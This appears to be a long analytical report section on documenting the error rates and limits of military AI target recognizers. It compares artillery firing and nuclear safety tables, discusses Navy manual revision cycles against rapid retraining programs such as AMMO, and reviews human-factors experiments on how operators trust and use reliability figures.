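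A shortened figure can also omit part of the calculation. The 1977 volume gave each invented weapon a short name made of two distances in hundreds of meters, one for its effect on tank crews and one for the safety of unwarned troops in the open. A "6-38" had a safety radius of about 3,800 meters. But this radius left out the buffer, so an officer who relied on the name would have made no allowance for a miss.

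The volume dealt with uncertainty better in its tables of expected damage, which gave pairs of figures such as .8/.9. This pair meant that an attack would be very likely to damage at least 80 percent of the target and would damage 90 percent on average. The volume added that the digits were not meant to imply certainty about their precision. Testers could report a detection rate the same way, with a cautious figure next to the average, so that a crew could see from the gap how much the testers didn't know.

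### What makes these tables work

All three kinds of table use a few facts that the user already has or can measure:

| Table | What the user looks up | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-estimate distances | Weapon, its range, level of risk | How close to friendly troops to allow fire |
| Firing-table probable errors | Gun, ammunition, charge, range | How much scatter to allow for |
| Nuclear safe distances | Weapon, its range, troops' protection, degree of risk | Whether to fire, move the aim point or withdraw troops |

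Artillery crews can often detect even small variations in their ammunition. Manufacturers stencil a shell's weight class on its side, and a crew can measure the temperature of its propellant. But an enemy truck has no marking to show whether a target recognizer's training data included vehicles like it.

The underlying processes are also stable. A shell of a given type scatters this year much as it did last year, and when the Army changes the gun or the ammunition, the old table clearly no longer applies. Barrel wear changes a gun's performance gradually, and crews can measure the loss of muzzle velocity and correct for it.

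Gunners also get feedback from each shot. According to Dickinson, a gunner with a firing table and an observer could typically hit the target with the third or fourth shell. The table only had to get the first shell close enough for the observer to correct the next one. Gunners can also fire at a known location and use the miss to adjust their later fire, which is called registration. A recognizer's crew could run a similar check by pointing the sensor at a few of its own vehicles before a mission. That might expose a badly set threshold or a faulty camera, but it wouldn't show how the software handles vehicles the crew doesn't have.

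The format also appears in short guides and on subjects other than weapons. *IRPG 2025* (2025), a pocket guide for wildland firefighters, has an entry that covers both the probability of ignition and the moisture of fine fuels such as dry grass. A probability can therefore fit in a pocket guide if it depends on something the reader can check on the spot.

Where these conditions didn't hold, the nuclear manuals did not guarantee a safe distance. The 1968 manual from the Departments of the Army and the Navy gave distances at which an explosion would start fires, but according to the manual, nobody could predict how far those fires would spread. The radiation that an explosion induces in the soil was too variable to predict with reasonable accuracy, so the manual gave rough radii and treated everything inside them as a hazard area that troops had to monitor with instruments. Its fallout predictions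 were good enough to show where to start looking, but not to be the only basis for moving troops out.

### Which limits of a recognizer would fit

Some of a recognizer's limits resemble a shell's scatter, and others are closer to fallout:

| Limit | Can the crew observe the condition? | How stable is its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Range and resolution | Yes | The geometry is fixed, but retraining can change how much detail the software needs |
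| Viewing angle | Yes, from altitude and distance | Fairly stable for one model version |
| Rain or fog | Roughly | Stable for one version, but may depend on the background |
| Mix of objects | Only by estimate | The formula is fixed, but the mix changes from road to road |
| Unfamiliar target variant | Often not | Unknown until somebody tests it |
| Deception | Not if it succeeds | The enemy can change it deliberately |

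Resolution is the easiest case. If each pixel of a camera covers 20 centimeters at 2 kilometers, it covers 60 centimeters at 6 kilometers, so a vehicle 6 meters long shrinks from 30 pixels to 10. If tests show that the recognizer needs at least 15 pixels, its limit is 4 kilometers, an ordinary envelope that the crew can check with a rangefinder. That limit would still need testing, because other things can change with range. In the South Korean trials, for example, the Apache's radar counted fewer targets at 3 kilometers than at 6.

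The mix of objects is harder because the crew has to supply a base rate it doesn't know. The arithmetic that turns a base rate into a predictive value is as dependable as anything in a firing table, and a writer could print the answers for several base rates. When the crew can't tell which answer applies, the nuclear tables suggest assuming the worst plausible case. A crew would then treat every road as mostly civilian unless it had good reason not to. This would protect the families on the highway, but a crew facing an armored column would lose time checking labels that were nearly all correct. Safe distances cause a similar delay, because troops who stay farther back can't follow up an attack as quickly.

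The method fails entirely for unfamiliar variants. Someone using a risk-estimate table knows which weapon is firing and can easily see if the table has no distance for it. A crew looking at a truck variant that the developers never photographed may see an ordinary truck, and the recognizer may give it a high score, so the crew would have no reason to check whether the variant is missing from the table. A list of the tested variants would help when the crew could identify the truck unaided, but the recognizer is most useful when the crew can't.

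An enemy can use deception to exploit a recognizer's weaknesses, whereas the wind doesn't change in response to a gunner's table. An enemy who learns that a recognizer misses tanks under a certain kind of netting will buy more of it, and the detection rate measured in tests could then be wrong in combat. Keeping the figures secret would slow this down, but it would also keep them from some of the people who need them, and an enemy could still find the weakness by trial and error.

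The frequency of change also matters. *JFIRE* has had nine editions since 1989, about one every four years, which is reasonable for distances that change only when weapons do. Developers can retrain a recognizer much more often than an army replaces its howitzers. For new artillery, the Firing Tables Branch put together a provisional table from whatever test firings were available. It was less accurate than the final table, and testers used it to conduct the remaining trials before the weapon and its final table went to the troops.

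## Can revision of the manuals keep pace with retraining?

Suppose a naval helicopter crew notices that its recognizer labels fishing boats as patrol boats at dusk. Someone has to add this to the manual to warn other crews. If developers retrain the recognizer before the revision comes out, the new entry may describe a fault that no longer exists.

### From an observation to a page

In its 2008 order, the U.S. Navy aimed to review each aviation tactics volume every 24 months, in four phases: pre-conference, conference, production and distribution. The crew could report the dusk problem to the model manager, the main contact for the aircraft type the volume covers. Experts from fleet squadrons would decide at the conference whether to include it, and a team at Nellis Air Force Base would produce the new edition. The Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center had to limit the volumes to a size the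 team could produce, so a table of error rates would compete with other material for space.

A crew that reported the problem just after a conference might wait almost two years for the next one. If reports came in at random times, the average wait would be a year, and producing and distributing the revision would take more time after that.

The technical volumes had no revision schedule or conference. Engineers were to update them and republish them electronically as aircraft, weapons or acquisition programs changed, or as "other events" occurred. Retraining would presumably count as such an event, though the order doesn't mention it. It also sets no deadline, so an update might take days or years.

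This difference matters because a recognizer's error rates and the rules based on them would probably be in separate volumes. Engineers could publish a new false-declaration rate in March, while the tacticians' rule based on the old rate stayed in force until the following year.

The U.S. Navy may have changed these arrangements in the order's 2018 edition, which GlobalSpec lists as active. The catalogue entry shows that a different office at Navy headquarters is now responsible for the order, and it lists the fleet and systems commands that must follow it. It doesn't mention the review cycle, so the Navy may have kept, shortened or dropped the 24-month interval.

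The Navy can also publish between editions. An interim change amends part of a flight manual, and an interim flight clearance sets temporary limits for equipment that the permanent volumes don't yet cover. The tactical memorandum is the equivalent for tactics. The 2008 order doesn't specify who approves a tactical memorandum or how long approval should take, so it is unclear how quickly one could reach the crews of other helicopters.

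### The Air Force's bulletins

Air Force Space Command's *Tactics Development Program* (2016) describes the faster routes in much more detail. The command, now the Space Force, dealt with satellites and computer networks, not target recognizers on aircraft. But it published its tactics through the same squadron at Nellis that maintained the Navy's volumes, and it also reviewed each volume about every two years.

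Anyone could submit a tactics improvement proposal. It went up through the squadron, the wing and the numbered air force (a headquarters above several wings) to a board that met once a year, normally in October. The board could recommend approving the proposal, testing it further, passing it to the board for the combat air forces, or denying it. The command's director of operations made the final decision.

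In urgent cases, a commander could sign a letter asking for an out-of-cycle decision. Headquarters then had one business day to give the proposal a tracking number, and the lower levels had three to review it. The board had to meet within another five, and its minutes had to go out one day after approval. These deadlines, ten business days in total, covered only the decision. Any testing the proposal needed had no fixed limit, and the board's shortest category for estimating its length was "90 days or less".

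The command also had two kinds of bulletin. A tactics bulletin officially updated a volume between rewrites, after review at every level. A flash bulletin was for information that would soon be out of date. It was faster because nobody above the squadron's commander had to review it before it went to Nellis for approval, but it had only unofficial status.

| Route | Who approves | Time in the rules |
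|---|---|---|
| Navy tactics volume (2008) | The Navy's director of air warfare | 24-month review |
| Navy technical volume (2008) | The Airworthiness Office | As needed, no deadline |
| Space Command tactics volume (2016) | The command's director of operations | Review about every two years |
| Tactics improvement proposal | The command's director of operations | Annual board, or ten business days out of cycle |
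| Tactics bulletin | The commander of the Air Force Warfare Center | Six working days for headquarters, no deadline for the other steps |
| Flash bulletin | The commander of the squadron at Nellis | No deadline |

A flash bulletin about fishing boats at dusk could probably go out within days, but teaching crews to act on it would take longer. Once the command approved a tactics document, units had 120 days to train their instructors and another 90 to get ready to train and evaluate everyone else. Commanders could use a new tactic earlier, as soon as headquarters declared it ready or a test report confirmed that it worked.

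Crews also couldn't use a tactics improvement proposal to request a software change, which needed a different form, or to correct a technical manual, which needed a third. For electronic warfare equipment, crews could file an operational change request for new data or software if a system failed to distinguish a threat. A crew that found a fault in a recognizer would want something very similar, but it would then have two requests moving through separate offices, one to fix the software and one to tell other crews how to work around the fault until it was fixed.

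The instruction does not ensure that the office that fixes the software will tell the office that published the workaround. Even if a unit notices that a tactic is no longer relevant, Air Force Space Command removes the tactic only when it next rewrites the volume. A warning that took two weeks to approve could therefore take two years to withdraw. This is reasonable for most tactics, since an unnecessary precaution usually does less harm than a missing one, but it suits equipment whose faults last for years.

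The volume of work would also be a problem. One of Air Combat Command's annual tactics conferences drew about 600 participants and produced 68 proposals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Those proposals covered all the combat air forces, whereas a single recognizer with a new version every week would give the same people 52 sets of limits to consider in a year.

### Project AMMO

At least one American recognizer could realistically get a new version every week. Navy drones search the seabed for mines, and software marks the objects in their sonar images that might be explosives rather than, say, fish traps. In 2022 the Navy began working on faster updates with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Verdict (2024) reported that they were concerned that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. The project is called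 Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations (AMMO).

The Navy needs frequent updates because a mine looks different against sand than against rock or debris. "Your AI has to adapt to a different ocean", Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit told Bloomberg in a 2024 report republished by the shipping news site gCaptain. Enemies also change their mines and tactics.

Updating the target recognition models on the Navy's underwater drones used to take six months. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy cut this by 97 percent at an exercise in the fall of 2023, which works out to five or six days. Part of the saving comes from the Navy now being able to send a new model to a drone that has surfaced, instead of having to take the drone out of the water.

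Officials also told Bloomberg that the software had halved the time to search the seabed and that missions needed ten fewer sailors. These figures come from people who run the project, and they measure speed and labor. They don't include the detection rate before and after an update, which a manual writer would need.

The project has since grown. The Navy awarded the software company Domino Data Lab $16.5 million in 2025, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the work would expand beyond mines. A contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in April 2026, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Stone, 2026) quoted a Domino executive who said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week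 rather than a year". A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment, and the article doesn't establish whether drones in the strait were using recognizers that the Navy had updated this way.

Some retraining is already much faster. Peck's *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (2026) reports that the Navy tried out a Lockheed Martin sonar recognizer in the summer of 2026, during the RIMPAC naval exercise off Hawaii. Two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating underwater microphones, and the software helped their crews pick out a target from the other sounds. When the crews came across a new sound, operators on the ground labeled it, retrained the model and sent a small update back to the helicopter over an encrypted link, according to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026). Lockheed Martin says each round of retraining took less than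 five minutes.

The crew could therefore take off with one model version and land with another. Even a flash bulletin issued the same day would be too late to help them. Lockheed Martin partly paid for this demonstration, and the Navy may decide not to let crews work this way, but the technical obstacle to changing a recognizer during a flight is largely gone.

### One edition and 104 versions

Weekly updates to a recognizer would produce about 104 versions in one 24-month cycle. The real number may be much lower, since the public figures for AMMO show how quickly the Navy can produce an update, not how often it does. Monthly updates would produce 24. Even the old pace of one every six months would have produced four, so a printed page would have matched the current version for only about a quarter of the cycle.

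An out-of-date manual can warn about errors that retraining has fixed and omit errors that it has introduced. Suppose the manual warns that version 7 confuses fishing boats with patrol boats at dusk. Developers fix this in version 12, but the warning stays in the manual, so crews keep flying closer to check boats that the recognizer now labels correctly. Version 20 then starts to miss patrol boats that are towing something, and the manual doesn't warn crews about it.

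The outdated warning wastes time, may expose the helicopter to fire, and may lead crews to doubt the manual's other warnings. But crews may discover the mistake, because they keep checking boats and finding that the labels are right. The missing warning is more dangerous because crews have no reason to check. If version 20 shows no box around a patrol boat, the crew may learn about the fault only when the boat opens fire.

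How quickly a page goes out of date depends on how often retraining removes faults and adds new ones. Suppose each weekly version has a 1 percent chance of fixing any given fault, and that fixed faults never return. After 104 versions, about 35 percent of the faults in the manual would still exist. If the chance were 5 percent, only about one in 200 would. And if each version had a 5 percent chance of introducing a new fault that deserved a warning, about five such faults would appear during the cycle. Even fairly rare changes would therefore add up over 104 versions. These rates are invented, and the public accounts of AMMO don't provide real ones.

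The Navy might not notice a new fault for some time either. A developer who checked each weekly version only against last year's images could easily miss one, as the Dutch tests with artificial thermal images showed.

Testers have to measure a limit before anyone can print it, so faster publishing wouldn't solve this. If testing one version in every combination of conditions took six weeks, a recognizer retrained weekly would be six versions ahead by the end. Old recordings wouldn't help in the RIMPAC example, because the operators had just heard the new sound for the first time. They might have only a few minutes of it, enough to retrain the model but far too little to estimate how often it will miss the same submarine at another depth or distance.

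### Freezing the version

The Navy could keep one version of the recognizer in service for as long as the manual page describing it was valid. Testers would have time to examine that version, writers would know which software they were describing, and crews could get used to its mistakes. Compliance would also be easy to check, since every aircraft would have the same version number.

The Navy had something like this before AMMO, although not by design. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains that updates to the drones' recognizers had to wait for hardware maintenance. The Navy considered this a serious weakness and paid to fix it. A drone that can't recognize a new type of mine is of little use against those mines, even if its manual describes the problem accurately.

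Freezing the software also wouldn't keep the page accurate if the drone's operating conditions changed. Suppose testers measured an 85 percent detection rate for Russian mines on the Baltic seabed. In the Strait of Hormuz, the same version would face different mines on a different seabed, and that figure might be badly wrong.

A two-year freeze would therefore be hard to justify for mine hunting, but shorter freezes are more attractive. A unit could keep one version of the recognizer for a deployment, or a helicopter crew could keep the version it was briefed on until it landed, with exceptions for a new threat. Crews would then at least know which version they were using, although the Navy would lose some of the advantage it tested at RIMPAC.

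Running both versions at once might avoid part of this loss. The crew would see labels from the tested version as usual, and the display would mark any that only the new version had produced. A crew hunting a submarine could follow up a marked label knowing that nobody had measured how reliable it was. This would take more computing power, complicate the screen, and work less well if the two versions disagreed often.

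Current policy also favors quick updates. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for vendor arrangements that let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). That target is for commercial models in general, and a recognizer that a contractor trains for the Navy may never be publicly released. But a program manager who wanted to hold back a new version for six months of testing would be going against the policy's general direction. Domino describes a similar emphasis in the Navy's July 2026 data and AI strategy, which measures how long the service takes to turn raw data into an effect on operations.

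### Limits that outlast a version

Writers could instead leave out anything that retraining might change. The instruction "Confirm every label through the sight before firing" would be as sound for version 104 as for version 1. A warning that the recognizer can't detect a mine buried too deep for the sonar would also remain sound, because training can't recover information the sensor never collected. Limits of this kind would fit a 24-month cycle well, and the manuals already have good formats for them.

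But a crew would then know to be careful without knowing whether dusk, fishing boats or towed objects required the most care. Some limits that look physical, such as the number of pixels a recognizer needs, also depend on the recognizer's version.

A minimum standard would be a more useful kind of lasting limit. The manual could state that every version in service had detected at least 90 percent of patrol boats in a fixed set of daylight tests. The Navy would refuse to release any version that fell short, so the page would stay correct through all 104 versions. Crews could then plan around 90 percent, even if the current version was better.

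This would require a test before every release, with enough trials for each condition the standard covers, and the result would be only as reliable as the test. Repeated testing also gives substandard versions more chances to pass by luck. If developers submitted a slightly substandard version every week, and each had a 5 percent chance of passing, about five would pass in two years. Developers might also gradually fit the recognizer to the test, so the Navy would have to keep adding new recordings.

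A minimum standard would not alert crews to a new fault that the test doesn't cover. The version that misses boats with a tow could pass every week if no boat in the test was towing anything. The standard would be very useful for limiting how bad known problems could get, but crews would still need another way to learn about unexpected ones.

### A page for each version

An electronic manual could show the page that matches the recognizer on board. The recognizer would report its version number, and the manual would display the limits listed for that version, or show that none were listed. Removing a warning would be as quick as adding one, because if version 12 fixed a fault, its page would omit the warning about it.

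Much of what the Navy needs to keep the manuals current already exists, including electronic volumes and approved planning software. If the Navy can send a new model to a helicopter in flight, it can send a page stating the model's limits along with it. It could also refuse to load a model that arrived without that page, which would prevent crews from using a new version with an old version's limits.

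AMMO may also produce some of the information for the pages. Stone reported that Domino's software lets the Navy monitor how well its models perform in the field and identify failures. A false declaration is fairly easy to record, because someone eventually looks at the object and finds that it is something else, such as a fish trap. A missed mine enters the records only if somebody finds it another way. Pages that relied on field reports would therefore tend to cover false declarations better than misses, unless the Navy regularly searched some areas twice.

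Approval is harder to speed up. If an engineer had to sign every page, weekly versions would require 104 signatures in two years for each recognizer, and an update during a flight would have to wait for someone to read the test results. The Navy could instead have engineers approve the tests and the software that turns the results into a page, then treat every page produced that way as approved. Engineers approve planning software in a similar way, without inspecting each answer it gives a pilot. This would work for tables of error rates but would be much riskier for instructions such as when to fire without confirming a label, because those depend on tactical judgment that test results can't supply.

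It therefore makes sense to divide the material by how quickly it changes. The tactics manual would keep the rules and physical limits that hold for every version, and could include the minimum standard. The electronic page would give the rates and known faults of one version and clearly mark untested conditions. Between flights, a unit would change versions only for a reason, such as a new kind of mine. The paper pocket guides that the Navy planned to keep would have room only for the lasting rules, which is probably all they should contain.

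Even a perfectly matched page would help only if the crew noticed what had changed. Each weekly page would look much like the last, with perhaps one rate halfway down a table raised from 4 to 11 percent. The Navy could highlight the change or brief crews on it before takeoff. But at the speed of the RIMPAC trial, the new page would reach the crew while they were monitoring up to eight sonobuoys and trying to find a submarine.

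## Do operators see, understand and act on written limits?

A helicopter crew that receives a new page of error rates during a submarine hunt may not read it. Even a crew with plenty of time benefits from a written limit only if it can get the page, understands it and acts on it. Researchers have studied the last step in some detail, mostly by giving people a simulated aid and telling some of them how often it is right.

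### What reaches the cockpit

A Navy pilot with the right clearance can read an error rate in a classified tactics volume on the ground but may have only the pocket guide in flight.

American secrecy rules give officials grounds for putting a recognizer's weaknesses in a classified volume. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets officials classify information about the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to national security. Under the order, readers must have a clearance and need the information for their work.

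Officials have good reason to use these powers, because an enemy can exploit a recognizer's weaknesses. Even a list of the target variants tested would help an enemy by showing which vehicles the testers left out.

A pocket guide can also fall into enemy hands when an aircraft goes down, so its writers have a further reason to omit sensitive figures. An enemy would learn very little from the instruction to confirm every label through the sight, but might try disguising rocket launchers as trucks after reading that the recognizer already labels one launcher in five as a truck. Secrecy may therefore leave the crew with the general instruction but without the details they need to judge when it matters most.

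A briefing officer can still go over the classified figures with crews before takeoff, and an electronic manual could display them in flight if the crew could erase it quickly. Access is harder for people who act on the recognizer's output without operating it. If a drone crew radios a tank sighting to an allied artillery battery, the battery may not be allowed to read the drone's manuals, so it would receive the label without the error rate.

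### Readable sentences and difficult numbers

In the 1970s the U.S. Navy sponsored a formula for checking whether sailors could read their training manuals. The result, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A writer could use it to check these two statements about a recognizer:

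- The software labels 9 percent of trucks as launchers.
- Of the software's launcher labels, 9 percent are trucks.

Each statement has nine words and 13 syllables, so the formula puts both at about fifth grade. But they mean very different things, because the second also depends on how many trucks and launchers are in view. On a road with 200 trucks and 10 launchers in the rain, the invented recognizer from the draft warning would label 18 trucks and 8 launchers as launchers, so 69 percent of those labels would be on trucks. A readability check can't show that a crew has confused the two statements.

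Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, list several reasons why people find such figures hard. People may not know the base rate, may ignore it when they do, or may confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. To make sure the students in their own experiment understood, the researchers showed each one a table of right and wrong answers, explained how to calculate a figure from it, and set a problem with new numbers. If a student struggled, they repeated the explanation until the student got the answer right.

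A classroom instructor can do the same for a crew, but a written page can't. Even teaching may not be enough. The Army had taught probable error to the artillerymen who mistook the scatter of their shells for the accuracy of their guns.

The words "warning" and "caution" can also mislead readers because they have more than one meaning. In some alarm experiments that Du and colleagues describe, both words meant that a target was present, and "warning" meant that it was more probable. Military manuals use the same words to grade harm. A crew whose display used them for probability and whose manual used them for severity would have to remember which meaning applied, perhaps during an attack.

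An accurate warning can also seem wrong to crews who repeatedly check for an error and never find one. Suppose a manual tells crews to confirm every label because 1 percent of labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that a crew checks 100 labels without finding a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) warn in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* that soldiers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore valid ones. The earlier alarm studies they review disagree about how serious this is. Some found that false alarms and misses did similar damage, and a few found that people trusted a system prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses.

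These studies are about signals that interrupt people while they work. A printed notice can't interrupt anyone, so it may annoy a crew less, but it is easier to forget.

### What operators work out for themselves

Written limits would matter less if crews could judge a recognizer's reliability by using it. The evidence suggests that people notice large differences between aids but adjust poorly to them.

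Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and asked them to decide whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an automated aid that was correct about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Relying on the aid too much was more common than relying on it too little, with rates of 0.27 and 0.13, and this held at all three accuracy levels.

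Monfort and colleagues asked 140 students and online workers to find tanks in computer-drawn grassland, with help from an aid that placed icons above the tanks. Each participant used six versions of the aid, which were correct for between 25 and 100 percent of the targets. The researchers told them only that some versions would be more accurate than others. For some participants, the aid erred by leaving tanks unmarked, and for the rest, by placing tank icons above houses.

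False icons hurt performance more than missing ones, and errors did more harm when the vehicles were far away. These differences had less effect on how much participants said they trusted the aid or how hard they found the work. Participants may not have noticed how much their performance had changed. A crew that didn't notice such a change could report in good faith that the recognizer was causing no trouble.

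First impressions can also persist after the facts behind them have changed. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 28 people in an F-16 simulator, half of whom had a military flying background. Participants controlled four drones through a tablet and had to tell enemy air defense emitters from decoys. The tablet gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 percent for each of five objects per mission. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a high score as a recommendation to attack, but the experimenters deliberately made some scores wrong.

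After each decision, the tablet showed whether the participant had been right. On a scale of 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 in missions that began with good recommendations and 2.37 in those that began with bad ones. In one mission, the first three recommendations were right and the last two wrong, yet trust was not significantly lower than in the mission where all five were right.

This is worrying for a recognizer that works well in clear weather and badly in rain, because a crew might form its opinion before the rain starts and keep it afterward. However, trust seemed to reset with each new mission, so a good or bad first flight may not bias a crew for long. The simulator company CAE employed both researchers and paid for the study. Five objects in a mission are also too few to show much about how trust changes.

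Military drone operators have also had trouble telling a good aid from a mediocre one. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in which 22 operators used a simulated target identification system during an hour-long mission. The system reported armored personnel carriers, which the operators had to verify. It was 90 percent accurate for half of the operators and 70 percent for the others.

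The groups' trust in the system did not differ significantly on two standard questionnaires, but the operators with the better system agreed more strongly that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. The study was small, partly because the pandemic kept the laboratory from recruiting the 34 operators it wanted.

The operators had already worked more than 12 hours, and the most tired of them showed the largest difference in trust between the good and the mediocre system. This would be evidence against a manual's warning that tired crews accept labels they would otherwise question. But dividing the 22 operators by fatigue and system accuracy gives six groups averaging fewer than four people, which is too few to settle the matter.

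The trust people report in automation may not predict their behavior. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 active-duty military aviators perform four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general attitude to automation nor the trust they reported after a trial predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their mental workload was high.

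Asking crews whether they trusted a recognizer, or even whether they knew its limits, would therefore be a weak test of how they rely on it. Researchers are still investigating how well people can estimate an aid's reliability. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), published in *Human Factors* in March, examines how those estimates change with experience of an aid and with how noticeable its errors are.

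### Telling people a number

Telling people how reliable an aid is might help if they are poor at working it out themselves. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with a simulated rifle-mounted identification aid. The real device sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. The aid was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly. When no answer came, it reported "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder had not replied.

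The researchers told half of the participants how likely an "unknown" soldier was to be an enemy. They also calculated how ready an ideal participant would be to shoot, given the share of enemies and the rewards and penalties for each decision. Comparing this ideal with the participants' actual readiness showed whether they relied on the aid too much or too little.

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes the Canadian defense research project that included the experiment. It reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability on their own, but those who learned the true figure relied on the aid appropriately. It also reports that participants' beliefs about reliability matched their trust, and their trust matched their reliance, but the link between belief and reliance was weak. A crew could therefore believe the correct figure and still rely on the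 aid too much or too little.

Other experiments had mixed results. Du and colleagues describe several:

| Experiment | What participants learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues, 2002 | Total errors over 200 slides | They rated the aid more favorably |
| Walliser and colleagues, 2016 | Overall accuracy of target recognizers on four drones | Better strategy and task performance |
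| Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004 | That the aid caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults | No clear benefit |
| Fletcher and colleagues, 2017 | Likelihood of a target, as rings around sonar returns | No better at telling targets from noise |

Most experimenters in this field simulate the aid's mistakes with a statistical model instead of running real recognition software. This lets them set the aid's reliability exactly, but it also makes the errors more regular than those of a learned recognizer, whose mistakes may cluster in a few places or on one kind of truck.

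Du and colleagues thought the results might differ because researchers had disclosed different kinds of figures, so they compared three kinds in one experiment, using data from 60 university students. Each student had to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, which stood for flying a swarm of drones, and also look for a person in four photographs from the drones. Each trial lasted ten seconds. Students could see the display for only one task at a time, and switching took half a second.

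An automated detector called out "Danger" when it found a person and otherwise stayed silent. Every student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a better one. A person was present in 30 percent of the trials, but the researchers did not tell the students this. One group was told how often the detector was right overall. A second group was told its predictive values, meaning how often an alarm was right and how often silence was right. The third was told how often the detector sounded an alarm when a person was there and how often it stayed silent when nobody was, which is equivalent to a detection rate and a false-declaration rate.

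The students heard their figures before the task began and could see them on the screen throughout:

| What the group learned | Figures for the weaker detector | Silences that students left unchecked, weaker / better detector | Points per trial out of 15, weaker / better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 54% of alarms right, 92% of silences right | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
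| Detection and correct-silence rates | 87% of people detected, 69% of empty scenes silent | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

The third group scored lowest with both detectors. The figures it received were as accurate as the other groups', but to work out when to check, the students had to combine them with a base rate they didn't know. Many checked when the detector was silent, although its silence was nearly always correct, and they steered worse as a result. Du and colleagues recommend against presenting these rates directly.

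This result is awkward for manual writers because the figures testers can supply are detection and false-declaration rates. Predictive values worked better in the experiment, but the researchers could calculate them only because they had chosen the share of trials in which the photographs showed a person.

The experiment had no control group that was given no figures, so it shows that detection rates are worse than the other two kinds of figure, but not whether they are worse than giving no figure at all. Predictive values left the students more attention for steering, but the type of figure had no significant effect on how accurately they found people, how much they trusted the detector, or how often they accepted an alarm without looking.

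Students in every group looked for themselves after many alarms, partly because some found the steering boring. A helicopter crew has stronger reasons to look than the students did, but also stronger reasons not to if looking means staying in view of the enemy.

Appropriate reliance also depends on the stakes, so operators who are given a predictive value still have to decide whether to check. The weaker detector was silent in 26 of 50 trials and missed a person in two of those 26, so its silence was correct 92 percent of the time. Each miss cost a student at most 5 points. Checking every silence could therefore gain no more than about 0.4 points per check, and it was sensible not to. If each miss were a patrol boat about to open fire, a crew with the same 92 percent figure might be right to check every time.

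### Where the number appears

In another Canadian experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared four ways of displaying the rifle-mounted aid's predictive value. Two used a pie chart, and two used a random mesh that became sparser and dimmer as reliability fell. One display of each type included the figure in the identification signal, and the other showed it separately.

Bryant reported from the early results that participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the identification and its reliability were shown together, and that they told friend from foe better with the mesh. The mesh may have worked because it made a doubtful identification look doubtful, so participants didn't have to read a percentage and then decide how much to trust the identification beside it.

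More recent evidence is consistent with this. In *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025), participants seemed to make good use of likelihood cues only when the display combined them with the raw information. When a display can't do this, the paper recommends that the aid give a simple yes-or-no cue instead of a likelihood.

A table in a manual separates a likelihood from the raw information, because the crew sees a box around a vehicle on the display and has to remember the percentage from the manual. If the result carries over from screens to paper, it supports keeping likelihoods on the display and putting a clear instruction in the manual. That is a considerable extrapolation, though, because the experiment compared two outputs of a decision aid, not written pages.

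### Telling people about a flaw

Some limits of a recognizer are easier to describe than to quantify. An experiment at a Canadian defense laboratory came close to testing a written CAUTION about such a limit. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, gave 24 volunteers a simulated handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. Each volunteer played an infantryman at a fixed post and had to shoot only the enemies among figures that appeared one at a time.

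Everyone completed four blocks of trials in the same order:

1. The dots moved in real time.
2. The dots were 10 seconds out of date, and nobody told the volunteers.
3. The dots were still 10 seconds out of date, and the researchers told the volunteers about the delay.
4. The dots moved in real time again.

A soldier walking at a normal pace covers about 14 meters in 10 seconds, so a friend could easily be somewhere the map showed as empty. The volunteers shot significantly more friends in both delayed blocks than in the real-time ones. Telling them about the delay made no significant difference. They hit more than 90 percent of the enemies throughout, but with the delayed map they were more inclined to shoot at whatever appeared.

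The warning was true, specific and fresh in the volunteers' minds, but it didn't help. One likely reason is that it included no instructions on what to do. A volunteer who knew that the dots were old still had to imagine where each friend had gone since, while an armed figure was in view.

The U.S. Army bans AH-64D crews from using the aircraft's late position icons to locate friendly forces. Crews can follow this rule without estimating how far a friend has moved, and this experiment suggests that the rule is wise.

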